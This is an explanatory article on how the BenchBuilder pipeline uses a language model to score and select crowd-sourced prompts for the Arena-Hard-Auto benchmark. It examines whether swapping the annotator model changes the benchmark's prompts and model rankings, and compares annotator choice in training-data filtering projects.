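# Does a prompt-curation pipeline depend on its annotator model? Testing benchmark construction across model families

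## How a prompt-curation pipeline uses an annotator model

A benchmark for language models is a set of prompts and a method for scoring the answers. People can write the prompts by hand, but this is slow and expensive, and the prompts stop being useful once models can answer them easily or have been trained on them. Some benchmark builders therefore start from a large pool of prompts that real users typed into chatbots. They have a language model score each prompt for quality and keep those with high scores. This kind of procedure is a prompt-curation pipeline, and the model that scores the prompts is its annotator.

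The annotator model chooses a benchmark's prompts, roughly as an examiner chooses exam questions. A different annotator might choose different prompts, and the tested models might then rank in a different order. But different prompts need not change the ranking, since two exams with no questions in common may still rank a class the same way.

Much of the evidence concerns BenchBuilder, the pipeline that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks*. They used it to make Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts for testing chatbots, with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the main annotator.

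### From 200,000 prompts to 500

The pool held 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a prompt to two models at once and vote for the better answer. BenchBuilder first removes duplicates. It then converts each remaining prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. According to LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), a blog post from the research group behind the website, the embeddings came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. UMAP shortened the lists, and HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense patches of points, sorted the prompts into more than 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then named each topic. The grouping, not the naming, affects which prompts survive.

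Next the annotator reads every prompt and answers seven yes-or-no questions about it:

1. Specificity: does it ask for a particular output?
2. Domain knowledge: does it draw on one or more specific fields?
3. Complexity: does it have several components, variables or levels of reasoning?
4. Problem-solving: does the model have to work something out?
5. Creativity: does the approach call for some invention?
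6. Technical accuracy: does the answer have to be technically correct?
7. Real-world application: does it bear on practical use?

A prompt's quality score is the number of yes answers it receives, from 0 to 7. A topic's score is the mean of its prompts' scores. BenchBuilder discards low-scoring prompts and topics. Arena-Hard-Auto contains two prompts drawn at random from each of 250 surviving topics.

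The questions leave the annotator considerable room for interpretation. In the published code of *BenchBuilder*, they are longer than in the list above and lean towards programming and mathematics. Their examples of a specific output include code, a mathematical solution and a hardware recommendation. One question is whether the prompt varies in complexity "from straightforward tasks to more complex, multi-step problems". This makes sense for a set of prompts but very little for a single one, so two annotators could reasonably interpret it differently.

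The format of the annotator's reply also affects the score. The annotator must reply with a bracketed list of criterion numbers and no explanation. The script that parses the reply accepts a list of several numbers only if a comma and a space separate them. If the annotator leaves out the spaces or gives two different lists, the script records no criteria and the prompt scores 0. A new annotator could therefore cause good prompts to score 0 even if it chose the same criteria as the old one. Anyone who swaps annotators should check for this before interpreting the result.

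### Two prompts on their way through

When a visitor types an easy prompt such as "hello, how are you?", the pipeline places it in a topic of greetings. Almost any annotator would score the prompt at or near 0, because it asks for no particular output, needs no special knowledge and poses no problem. The prompt therefore fails the cut on prompt scores. It also lowers the mean score of its topic, which makes the other prompts in that topic less likely to pass.

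A programming puzzle that did make it into Arena-Hard-Auto is harder to judge. Three cards marked a, b and c lie in a row, and the user wants a C++ program that determines whether swapping at most one pair puts them in order. The puzzle clearly meets the criteria for specificity, domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy. It is debatable whether the task is complex, since three cards have only six arrangements, whether it takes creativity, and whether it has a real-world use. With a cut-off of 6, the puzzle passes only if the annotator says yes to at least two of these three.

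The other prompt that Arena-Hard-Auto drew from the same topic asks for a melody in the style of a folk tune, written in ABC notation, which represents music as letters. The topic is named "ABC Sequence Puzzles & Groups", and the clustering seems to have grouped music with card puzzles because both mention the letters ABC. The folk tune requires creativity and some knowledge of music, but it meets the criteria of complexity and problem-solving less clearly than the puzzle does. Both prompts depended on the topic's mean score, to which each contributed, so if the topic is close to the threshold, an annotator that gives the folk tune a low score can also remove the programming puzzle.

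Greetings will fail under any competent annotator. But the choice of annotator can change whether the benchmark includes prompts like these two, which score about a point from the cut-off.

### Which cut-offs did the builders use?

The published accounts of BenchBuilder give different cut-offs for quality scores. The 2024 version of *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* requires a score of at least 6 for each prompt and a mean of at least 5 for each topic. The LMSYS blog post sets the minimum topic mean at 6 and mentions no separate cut-off for prompts. The README for the official code gives both cut-offs as 6, but its sample command sets the topic cut-off to 3.

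The README also describes a preliminary filter that could matter more than any of these numbers. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, first labels the whole pool. BenchBuilder then drops every prompt that scores below 5 and every topic with a mean score below 3, and passes only the remaining prompts to GPT-4-Turbo. By this account, Arena-Hard-Auto had two annotators, both from OpenAI. Replacing only GPT-4-Turbo would leave the first filter in place, so the new annotator would never receive the prompts it removed.

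The first pass also changes what a topic mean of 6 implies, because the code averages only the prompts it receives. Suppose both annotators give a topic's ten prompts scores of 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The mean is 4.1, and the topic fails under either cut-off. But if the first pass has removed the bottom five, the mean of the rest is 6.4 and the topic passes. A cut-off of 6 after a first pass can therefore be more lenient than a cut-off of 5 without one. This might explain part of the disagreement between the paper and the other two accounts, though none of the three settles this. For the 500 released prompts, 6 looks like the better guess, since both the blog post and the README give that figure.

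A swap test rebuilds the benchmark with another annotator and keeps everything else fixed, including the cut-offs and the first pass. Anyone running the test therefore needs to know what the original cut-offs and first pass were.

### Does the quality score measure anything useful?

LMSYS checked this by sampling 50 prompts at each quality score and comparing the answers of GPT-4 with those of Llama-70b, a weaker model from Meta. GPT-4-Turbo decided which answer was better. The higher the quality score, the more often GPT-4 won, and the same trend appeared for Claude Sonnet against Claude Haiku and for Mistral-large against Mixtral. High-scoring prompts seem to show differences between models that low-scoring prompts don't. The evidence would be stronger if a model from another company had decided the winners, since GPT-4-Turbo was also one of the models that produced the quality scores.

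*BenchBuilder* reports a second check in its README, using a different pool, the WildChat collection of chatbot conversations. The pipeline selected 250 prompts from WildChat, and another 250 were drawn at random for comparison. Ten models answered both sets, and GPT-4-Turbo again compared the answers. The filtered set produced a model ranking with a 93.6% rank correlation to that of human voters, against 38.2% for the random set. A correlation over only ten models can move a lot when two or three of them change places, but the gap is still wide. Because filtering has such a large effect on the ranking, it matters which annotator model does it.

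### Annotator, judge and tested model

A language model can have three roles in this kind of benchmark, and the sources do not always distinguish between them. For example, the LMSYS blog post calls the model that labels prompts a "judge".

The annotator is used only to build the benchmark, and its input is prompts without answers. Once the 500 prompts are chosen, the tested model answers them and the judge scores the answers. In Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314, and picks one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. It makes each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite order, because judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. This gives 1,000 verdicts per tested model. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, turns them into a score that can be read as a win rate against the baseline,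 so GPT-4-0314 itself scores exactly 50.

GPT-4-Turbo annotated the prompts, one version of it judged the answers, and two other versions took the top places on the first leaderboard, with scores of 82.6 and 78.0. LMSYS warned alongside the leaderboard that a GPT-4 judge may favour GPT-4 answers and that language models could also bias the selection of prompts. With one model family in every role, a high score might reflect ability, the judge's bias towards the family or prompts that happen to suit it, and the leaderboard cannot separate these. Changing the judge changes the scores but leaves the 500 prompts as they were, so testing the annotator's effect requires replacing the annotator. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Meta's Llama-3-70B and reported similar gains.

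### How to compare two benchmarks

Arena-Hard-Auto relies mainly on three measures to determine whether gains are similar. Four models from the first leaderboard are enough to show how these measures work. Each score has a 95% confidence interval, obtained by resampling the verdicts 100 times and recomputing the scores each time (bootstrapping).

| Tested model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
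| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 57.1 to 62.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 44.7 to 49.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5 | 38.7 to 44.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 41.1 | 38.6 to 43.5 |

Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. Four models make six pairs. Only the intervals for Haiku and Llama-3-70B overlap, so separability is 5 out of 6, or 83%. The measure needs no outside reference, and a benchmark can score well on it while ranking every model in the wrong place.

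Confidence agreement compares the benchmark with a reference ranking, here one based on human users' votes. It is the average score over the pairs of models that the reference separates. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark separates it in the same order, −1 if it separates it in the opposite order, and 0 if it cannot separate it. Suppose, for illustration, that voters ranked the four models Sonnet, Opus, Haiku, Llama-3-70B, and that their votes separated every pair except Opus and Haiku.

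| Pair | Ahead on the benchmark | Ahead in the invented votes | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Sonnet | Opus | Sonnet | −1 |
| Opus, Haiku | Opus | unclear | left out |
| Opus, Llama-3-70B | Opus | Opus | +1 |
| Sonnet, Haiku | Sonnet | Sonnet | +1 |
| Sonnet, Llama-3-70B | Sonnet | Sonnet | +1 |
| Haiku, Llama-3-70B | unclear | Haiku | 0 |

The sum is 2 over five pairs, so confidence agreement is 40%. This follows the rule in the blog post, which leaves out pairs that Chatbot Arena doesn't separate. The text of *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* also differs from the blog post here. It describes an average over all pairs, which would give 2 out of 6, or 33%. But the paper's reported agreement of 90.9% must come from the blog post's rule, because Chatbot Arena separates only 85.8% of the pairs, and no benchmark could score above that if the rest counted as zeros.

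Spearman correlation ignores the intervals and compares only the two rank orders. With *n* models, and *d* for the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

In the example, Opus and Sonnet swap ranks and the other two models keep theirs, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The benchmark ranks the wrong model first with confidence, even though a correlation of 0.8 sounds like a good match.

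LMSYS compared benchmarks on 20 models and found that MT-Bench, an older and smaller test, had a Spearman correlation of 91.3% with Chatbot Arena but a confidence agreement of only 26.1%. Its confidence intervals were so wide that it separated only 22.6% of model pairs. Arena-Hard-Auto had a Spearman correlation of 94.1% and a confidence agreement of 89.1%, and it separated 87.4% of pairs. The two benchmarks look nearly equal on Spearman correlation alone. Two annotators could look equal for the same reason, so a swap test that reports only a rank correlation is weak evidence that they are.

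### Why human votes are the yardstick

Chatbot Arena serves as the reference because Arena-Hard-Auto is meant to be a cheap substitute for it. A developer who wants to know how people will like a new model can put it on Chatbot Arena and wait for thousands of votes, or run the benchmark for about $25, so it makes sense to ask how well the benchmark predicts the votes. The votes come from people asking their own questions. By March 2024, LMSYS (2024) had collected over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models.

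A ranking by human votes is an imperfect reference for testing annotators because it still depends on which prompts go into it. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a second leaderboard, limited to prompts that Llama-3-70B judged to meet several criteria much like BenchBuilder's. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was about level with GPT-4-0314 on the general English leaderboard but fell well behind it on the hard-prompt leaderboard, where Claude 3 Opus also overtook Llama-3-70B. People cast the votes for both leaderboards, and only the selection of prompts differed. For the agreement figures in its blog post, LMSYS used the general English leaderboard, which no annotator had filtered. If the hard-prompt leaderboard were the reference instead, annotator models would have influenced the choice of prompts in both the reference and the benchmark.

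## The BenchBuilder test: replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-3-70B

The June 2024 version of *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* included LMSYS's earlier warning that language models could bias the choice of prompts. A later revision dropped the warning and added a test in which the researchers built a second benchmark with Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the annotator instead of GPT-4-Turbo. They ran ten of the 20 models from their main experiments on it and compared the results with human votes on Chatbot Arena. They did the same for the GPT-4-Turbo benchmark and for two random baselines, sets of prompts drawn from the same pool without quality filtering.

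These are the results in the revised version of *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*:

| Benchmark | Confidence agreement | Separability | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo as annotator | 88.4% | 88.9% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3-70B as annotator | 86.0% | 84.4% | 96.4% |
| Random baseline 1 | 55.8% | 68.9% | 73.3% |
| Random baseline 2 | 58.1% | 64.4% | 70.9% |

Both annotators did far better than random selection. Compared with the average of the two random baselines, GPT-4-Turbo gained about 31 points of confidence agreement, 22 of separability and 24 of Spearman correlation. Llama-3-70B gained 29, 18 and 24. "Similar gains" is a fair description for confidence agreement and Spearman correlation, but on separability Llama-3-70B achieved only four fifths of GPT-4-Turbo's gain.

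### How many pairs of models is that?

The percentages look more precise than they are, because ten models make only 45 pairs. The paper doesn't report counts, but a separability of 88.9% corresponds to 40 of the 45 pairs and 84.4% to 38, so the two annotators differ by two pairs. The two random baselines, at 31 and 29 pairs, also differ by two, and that difference comes only from random sampling.

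Confidence agreement leaves out pairs that the human votes cannot separate. Of the possible totals up to 45 pairs, only 43 can produce a score of 86.0%, so the votes must have left two of the 45 undecided. Out of 43 pairs, the agreement scores are 38 for GPT-4-Turbo and 37 for Llama-3-70B. The random baselines also fit this total, at 24 and 25.

Putting the two measures together gives more detail, provided the researchers calculated both from the same confidence intervals. The Llama-3-70B benchmark separated 38 pairs and had a net agreement score of 37. Suppose it had confidently put one pair in the wrong order. It would then need 38 correct pairs to reach a net score of 37, which makes 39 separated pairs, one too many. So it put no pair in the wrong order. The same reasoning for the other benchmarks gives this table, with two possibilities where the percentages allow both:

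| Benchmark | Same order as the votes | Opposite order | Not separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo as annotator | 38 or 39 | 0 or 1 | 5 or 3 |
| Llama-3-70B as annotator | 37 | 0 | 6 |
| Random baseline 1 | 27 | 3 | 13 |
| Random baseline 2 | 26 or 27 | 1 or 2 | 16 or 14 |

The slightly lower agreement score of the Llama-3-70B benchmark therefore comes entirely from pairs it could not separate. That benchmark did not confidently rank any pair in the opposite order from the voters, though the GPT-4-Turbo benchmark may have done so once. More prompts would narrow the confidence intervals and might separate some of the remaining six pairs.

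With either annotator, filtered prompts give at least ten more correctly ordered pairs than randomly selected prompts, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The annotators differ by only one or two pairs, which is too few to show that GPT-4-Turbo is better. The result doesn't show that they are equally good either, because with so few pairs in the test, a confidence interval around either percentage would be wide.

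### Two identical correlations

The two benchmarks may have ranked the models differently, even though their Spearman correlations with the human ranking are the same to one decimal place. With ten models, a correlation of 96.4% means that the squared rank differences add up to 6. Three separate swaps between neighbouring models would produce this sum, as would one model moving two places and shifting the two models it passes by one place each. In total, 51 different rankings have this correlation with the human ranking.

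Suppose one benchmark matches the voters' ranking except that it swaps the 1st and 2nd models, the 3rd and 4th, and the 5th and 6th. The other instead swaps the 2nd and 3rd, the 4th and 5th, and the 6th and 7th. Each correlates 96.4% with the voters' ranking, but they correlate only 86.7% with each other. They also rank different models first, so a developer looking for the best model would get a different answer depending on the annotator.

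That is the worst case, and the real rankings may well be closer. Publishing the two lists of ten models would show how close they are. The comparison with random selection is much clearer, since the squared differences for the random baselines add up to 44 and 48.

### Changing the judge or the tested models

The June 2024 version of *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* includes a similar experiment on the judge. The researchers kept the 500 Arena-Hard-Auto prompts, had four models judge the answers of 20 tested models, and compared each resulting ranking with human votes. Confidence agreement was 89.1% with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 84.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus and 65.6% with Llama-3-70B. Replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-3-70B therefore lowered agreement by 23.5 points in the judge role and 2.4 points in the annotator role. The two experiments used different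 numbers of tested models, but the contrast is too large to be explained by that alone.

Annotating may be easier for Llama-3-70B than judging. An annotator has to recognise that a prompt asks for, say, a technically correct program, while a judge has to notice a bug in the program and decide how much it matters. When LMSYS compared judgments by hand, it found that Claude 3 Opus often treated errors in code and mathematics as minor, while GPT-4-Turbo penalised the same answers heavily. Such differences don't arise when a model only labels prompts.

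The gains also depend on which models are tested and how the judge compares their answers. The June 2024 version compared Arena-Hard-Auto with two random baselines, using all 20 models, a version of GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and one verdict per prompt instead of two. Arena-Hard-Auto had a separability of 80.5%, against 74.7% and 76.3% for the baselines, a gain of 5 points over their average. In the ten-model test, the gain with the same annotator was 22 points.

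This 17-point difference is far bigger than the 4.4-point gap in separability between the two annotators. It probably has several causes, which the published figures don't separate. The 22-point figure describes GPT-4-Turbo's performance on a particular set of models under a particular procedure, and another set of ten models might have shown the two annotators further apart or closer together. Chance also affects the scores, as the two random baselines in the 20-model comparison had agreement scores of 57.5% and 66.1%.

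### The check on GPT-4-Turbo's labels

Benchmark results test an annotator indirectly, but the researchers also tested GPT-4-Turbo's labels directly. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro label 200 random prompts and treated the majority vote as the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo matched the majority vote 85.6% of the time.

The 85.6% figure must refer to individual yes-or-no labels, since 85.6% of 200 prompts is not a whole number. With seven criteria, 200 prompts have 1,400 labels, and GPT-4-Turbo differed from the majority on about 200 of them, an average of one per prompt. Some of these differences will cancel out, when a prompt gets a mistaken yes on one criterion and a mistaken no on another. But a single label can move a prompt's quality score between 6, which passes, and 5, which fails.

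An annotator could often match the majority vote without reading the prompts, by always giving the more common answer for each criterion. GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels for 75,000 prompts allow a rough estimate of how often. They marked 87.9% of the prompts as having a real-world application, for instance, and 26.1% as involving creativity. If the majority vote had the same proportions, this annotator would match it about 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo's 85.6% is clearly better, though less impressive than it would be if the baseline were zero.

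No human labelled any of the 200 prompts, and agreement among models is weak evidence that their labels are right. One of the three voters, GPT-4o, is an OpenAI model like GPT-4-Turbo, and a reference without it might have given GPT-4-Turbo a lower score. GPT-4o's vote decides the label only when Claude and Gemini disagree, but those labels are presumably the most debatable, where a family resemblance would matter most.

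Members of the same team later adopted a more thorough check when sorting Chatbot Arena prompts into categories. In *Chatbot Arena Categories*, Li, Chiang and colleagues recommend labelling 2,000 to 5,000 battles (a battle is a prompt with two competing answers) with one or more strong models. They then compare a cheaper open model's labels with these. For the creative writing category, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct matched GPT-4o-mini's labels 96.1% of the time. It found 96.6% of the prompts that GPT-4o-mini labelled as creative writing, but GPT-4o-mini gave the same label to only 66.7% of the prompts Llama selected.

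By these numbers, GPT-4o-mini would label about 75 of 1,000 prompts as creative. Llama would select about 109, including 36 that GPT-4o-mini rejected. The two models can therefore agree on 96.1% of all labels even when GPT-4o-mini rejects a third of the prompts Llama selects. Overall agreement is high because most prompts are obviously not creative writing, and the models easily agree on those. Prompts that score 6 or more are also a minority, so the 85.6% figure doesn't show how many of GPT-4-Turbo's selected prompts the majority would have selected.

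### Llama-3-70B and the Hard Prompts category

Llama-3-70B also annotated prompts for the Hard Prompts category of Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, according to the official *BenchBuilder* README. It labelled over a million prompts, and LMSYS reports that about 20% scored 6 or higher and entered the category. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 17.9% of its 75,000 prompts at 6 or higher, but that pool contained only deduplicated, single-turn conversations in English. The two shares are close, but the models could still select different prompts from the same pool.

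The June 2024 version of *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* also reports results that allow a second comparison of the two annotators, though it doesn't present them that way. GPT-4-Turbo chose the prompts for Arena-Hard-Auto, and Llama-3-70B chose those for the English Hard Prompts leaderboard. Arena-Hard-Auto had a confidence agreement of 92.0% with the Hard Prompts leaderboard and 89.1% with the general English leaderboard. Its Spearman correlation was also higher with the Hard Prompts leaderboard, at 96.4% compared with 94.1%.

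When one annotator selected a benchmark's prompts, the benchmark predicted human votes on another annotator's prompts slightly better than it predicted votes on unfiltered prompts, as expected if both annotators select for roughly the same thing. The comparison covers 20 models, or 190 pairs, which makes it stronger evidence than the swap test in that respect, but it is less controlled. Human voters produced one ranking and a GPT-4-Turbo judge produced the other, and the two prompt sets differ in size and sampling method. Both sets came from Chatbot Arena, so they may share some prompts.

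It is unclear whether the two annotators select prompts that are actually hard. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* suggests that the category may contain "prompts that present as hard" rather than prompts that current models find hard. An annotator sees only the prompt, so both GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3-70B could mistake a routine request full of technical terms for a hard one. The swap test would not detect this, because both benchmarks would contain the same kind of mistake. But the gains over random selection show that the chosen prompts are better than average at telling models apart, so the annotators can't be selecting only for the appearance of difficulty.

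### The WildChat experiment tests something else

The WildChat experiment changed the source of the prompts. The researchers again found a large gain over random prompts, which shows that BenchBuilder's method works on a second pool. The result is not further evidence on annotators, because a pipeline could pass this test and still depend heavily on its annotator.

The README for *BenchBuilder* reports Kendall's tau as well as Spearman correlation. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. It was 85.5% for the filtered prompts and 27.3% for the random ones. The README gives the number of tested models as ten, but neither value is possible for ten models without ties. Both values and the two Spearman correlations fit eleven models, perhaps because the fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314, was counted as one. If there were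 eleven models, the filtered prompts put 51 of 55 pairs in the same order as the human votes, and the random prompts put 35 in that order.

The abstract of the 2025 proceedings version of *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* mentions WildChat but not the annotator swap. Someone who reads only the abstract could mistake the claim about two datasets for a claim about robustness in general.

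### Missing details

The researchers don't name the ten tested models. The full list of 20 includes five models from OpenAI and one from Meta, and their scores on Arena-Hard-Auto range from 82.6 down to 8.6. Almost any reasonable set of prompts would easily separate ten models spread evenly over that range, but ten from the middle would be much harder to separate. The names would also show how many of the tested models belong to the annotators' families.

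The BenchBuilder paper does not name the judge for this test. A version of GPT-4-Turbo judged the earlier comparison with random baselines and probably judged this one too. If so, an OpenAI model still scored every answer after the annotator was replaced. That wouldn't invalidate the comparison, since the same judge would have scored both benchmarks, but the Llama-3-70B benchmark would not have been independent of OpenAI.

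Two other missing figures affect how to read the result: how often the annotators gave a prompt the same labels, and how many prompts the two benchmarks share. If the benchmarks share 400 of their 500 prompts, similar results are almost inevitable, and the finding is that the annotators agree. If they share only 20, the annotators may disagree a good deal, and the finding is that the ranking of models hardly depends on which good prompts a benchmark contains. These findings have different consequences for someone building a benchmark from a smaller pool, with fewer good prompts to choose from.

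If the researchers kept the first pass by GPT-3.5-Turbo for the swap test, it could have raised the overlap. In the June 2024 version, only 33.8% of the 75,000 prompts, or about 25,000, scored the 5 or more needed to get through that pass.

The test also had no repeated runs. BenchBuilder picks prompts at random within each topic, so running it twice with GPT-4-Turbo would produce two different benchmarks, and nobody has published how much their results would differ. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much of the two-pair gap in separability comes from the annotator. LMSYS did repeat the judging of one tested model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, three times, and its score stayed between 22.75 and 23.05. That small variation reflects only the judging, because the prompts stayed the same.

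A third annotator would also have helped. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3-70B differ in developer, training data and general ability, and one comparison cannot show which of these matters. If a model from a third family had also come within two pairs of the others, the case for robustness would be much stronger. The same result from a much weaker model would suggest that the outcome depends mostly on the seven questions and that almost any annotator would be adequate.

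Finally, the result is from 2024, and newer models have since replaced both annotators. The ten tested models also vary widely in ability, from GPT-4-Turbo down to Llama-2-70b-chat, so many pairs are easy to order. Someone building a benchmark now would mostly want to distinguish between strong models of similar ability, and a difference of two pairs out of 45 between annotators could matter more there.

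## How annotators differ in the prompts they select

Two annotators can answer BenchBuilder's seven questions about the same pool of prompts and select different ones. They may differ in strictness, with one saying yes more often so that more prompts reach a fixed cut-off. They may also differ in ordering, which means they disagree about which prompts deserve higher scores. Sometimes that disagreement follows subject matter, as when one annotator favours programming and the other favours history, and the two then have different topic profiles. A builder can cancel a difference in strictness by moving the cut-off, but this doesn't remove differences in ordering or topic profile.

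### Strictness at a fixed cut-off

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* gives the distribution of GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores for 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts:

| Minimum quality score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts | 95.4% | 83.5% | 61.9% | 48.7% | 33.8% | 17.9% | 0.2% |

Very few prompts score 7, so about 99% of those that pass a cut-off of 6 score exactly 6 and would fail with one fewer yes. If an annotator scored every prompt one point lower, about 150 of the 75,000 prompts would pass instead of 13,400, which is too few for a benchmark of 500, while scoring every prompt one point higher would let about 25,000 pass.

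A single criterion could cause much of such a shift. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled the great majority of prompts as having a real-world application, presumably including most of those that passed. An annotator that required more than a loose connection to practical use would score many of those prompts one point lower.

An annotator's strictness also affects which topics pass the cut-off. The paper lists a topic of physics problems with a mean score of 5.0 and one on image processing with a mean of 5.5. Both pass a cut-off of 5. If the annotator scored every prompt one point lower, the means would be 4.0 and 4.5, and both topics would fail.

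BenchBuilder draws 500 prompts however many pass, so the finished benchmark is the same size whether the annotator is lenient or strict. With a lenient annotator, those prompts will be easier on average, because they come from lists that include prompts and topics a stricter annotator would have rejected.

### Ordering and topic profile

Annotators with the same pass rate can still choose different prompts. One physics prompt gives an aeroplane's mass, speed and acceleration and asks for its final velocity and the net force on it. The paper lists it as meeting every criterion except creativity, for a score of 6. But under BenchBuilder's instructions, problem-solving is more than "following a fixed set of instructions", and this problem needs only two textbook formulas. An annotator that applied that instruction literally would give the prompt a 5 and reject it. If the same annotator applied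 the creativity criterion more loosely, it might accept a request for an advertising campaign instead, and its pass rate would stay the same.

Any disagreement of this kind can change whether a prompt passes the prompt cut-off. Topic means are more stable because random disagreements partly cancel out. If two annotators' scores for a prompt differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point, their means for a topic of 25 prompts will typically differ by only 1/√25, or 0.2 points. A consistent preference does not cancel out, so if one annotator scores every physics prompt half a point lower, the topic's mean falls by half a point however many prompts it contains. The physics topic is exactly at the cut-off of 5, so it would then fail, and the pipeline would drop the aeroplane problem along with the rest of the topic.

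Two annotators can be equally strict overall and still select different topics. Suppose annotator A gives database queries a mean score of 5.3 and screenwriting a mean of 4.7, while annotator B does the reverse. Each keeps only the topic it scored higher, so from these topics A's benchmark gets no screenwriting prompts and B's gets no database queries.

### Evidence from filtering training data

Researchers have studied the choice of annotator more closely when filtering web pages for training language models. Typically, a large model scores a sample of pages, and a small model learns to imitate those scores and then scores the rest. This evidence applies only indirectly to benchmarks, because these annotators score documents instead of prompts, usually for educational value.

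Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, developed a filtering method called JQL for 35 European languages. They started with 511 English documents that trained people had scored from 0 to 5, translated them, and compared twelve language models' scores with the human ones. Google's Gemma-3-27B was among the worst at matching the human scores exactly but among the best at ranking the documents, because its scores tended to be about a point too high.

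The researchers then had Gemma, Mistral-3.1-24B and Llama-3.3-70B score up to 500,000 documents in each language, and trained small filters on each model's scores. The filters used clearly different scales, with those trained on Gemma's scores giving the highest scores on average, followed by Mistral's and then Llama's. But they ordered documents similarly, with Spearman correlations above 0.87. The three large models' own scores had a correlation of 0.83.

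At a fixed cut-off of 3, Gemma's own scores keep the most documents, and Llama's keep more than Mistral's. The filters' average scores put the last two in the opposite order, but the two comparisons use different data, so they do not contradict each other. Still, the pass rate at the actual cut-off is a safer measure of strictness than the mean score.

Because of these differences in scale, Ali and colleagues used percentile cut-offs, which keep a fixed share of documents instead of everything above a fixed score. In their main experiments, they kept only documents in the top 40% or top 30% of each filter's scores. They also applied the Gemma and Llama filters separately to Spanish documents, kept the top 30% from each, and trained a language model on each selection. The two models performed very similarly. This is close to a swap test that controls for strictness, though it covers only one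 language. Both filters also used the same embedding model, which may have made their selections more alike than selections based directly on the annotators' scores would have been.

Two annotators whose scores have a correlation of 0.83 can still disagree about which documents are best. If the scores followed a bell curve, they would share only about 61% of their top 10%. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model tested, was less similar to the others. It ordered documents much less accurately and often returned invalid scores, so an annotator's size can matter as well as its family.

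### How other filtering projects chose an annotator

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes FineWeb-Edu, an educational dataset built with a fixed cut-off. Llama-3-70B scored about 500,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and a small classifier trained on those scores filtered 15 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). A cut-off of 3 kept 1.3 trillion tokens and a cut-off of 2 kept 5.4 trillion, so an annotator that scored pages one point higher could have made the dataset about four times as large.

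Before choosing Llama-3-70B as its annotator, Hugging Face compared it with two Mixtral models from Mistral and with a jury that pooled the scores of all three. It found that Llama alone "gave the most reliable results", but it published no figures and did not explain how it measured reliability, so readers can learn little from this finding about how much the selections differed.

Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes a later dataset, compares annotators more explicitly. The team had Claude Sonnet 4 and several candidate annotators score the same 10,000 samples, then calculated each candidate's mean squared error against Claude's scores. It chose Qwen3-235B for its balance of accuracy, language coverage and speed.

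Mean squared error combines differences in strictness and ordering. It equals the square of the average difference between the two sets of scores plus the variance of the differences. A candidate that always scores one point above Claude has an error of 1, although it orders the documents identically. A candidate that scores one point too high half the time and one point too low the other half also has an error of 1, but its ordering could be much worse. Hugging Face kept the top 10% of documents in each language for its educational dataset, so a constant one-point difference would not change which documents it kept. A rank correlation would have been a better way to compare candidates.

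Fixed cut-offs transferred poorly in the same project. On PDFs, a cut-off of 1.5 on the educational score removed 93.5% of the data, slightly more than a cut-off of 3 had removed from web pages. The annotator, the small model and the documents had all changed, so the annotator may explain only part of the difference.

### Nemotron-CC and the definition of quality

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2024) found much larger disagreements between the FineWeb-Edu classifier and another called DCLM. On one snapshot of the web, the two together selected 11.4 million documents as high quality, but both chose only 10.1% of these. The 1,000 web domains that contributed most to each selection had only 368 in common. Britannica and NASA were among the top 20 domains for FineWeb-Edu but not for DCLM, whose top 20 included IMDb and a fan-fiction site.

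This comparison changed the definition of quality as well as the annotator. FineWeb-Edu trained its classifier on Llama-3-70B's scores for educational value. DCLM trained its classifier to recognise text that resembles instructions with answers, or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The result shows how far selections can diverge when the definition changes. Two annotators given BenchBuilder's seven questions would at least be working from the same wording.

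Su and colleagues also made a comparison much closer to swapping one annotator for another. They trained two classifiers on the same documents, with the same 0-to-5 scale and embedding model, using scores from Mixtral 8x22B for one and NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B for the other. The Mixtral-based classifier rated 9% of the text as high quality, and the Nemotron-based one rated 14%. The paper doesn't report how much the selections overlapped, so it is unclear how differently the classifiers ranked the text.

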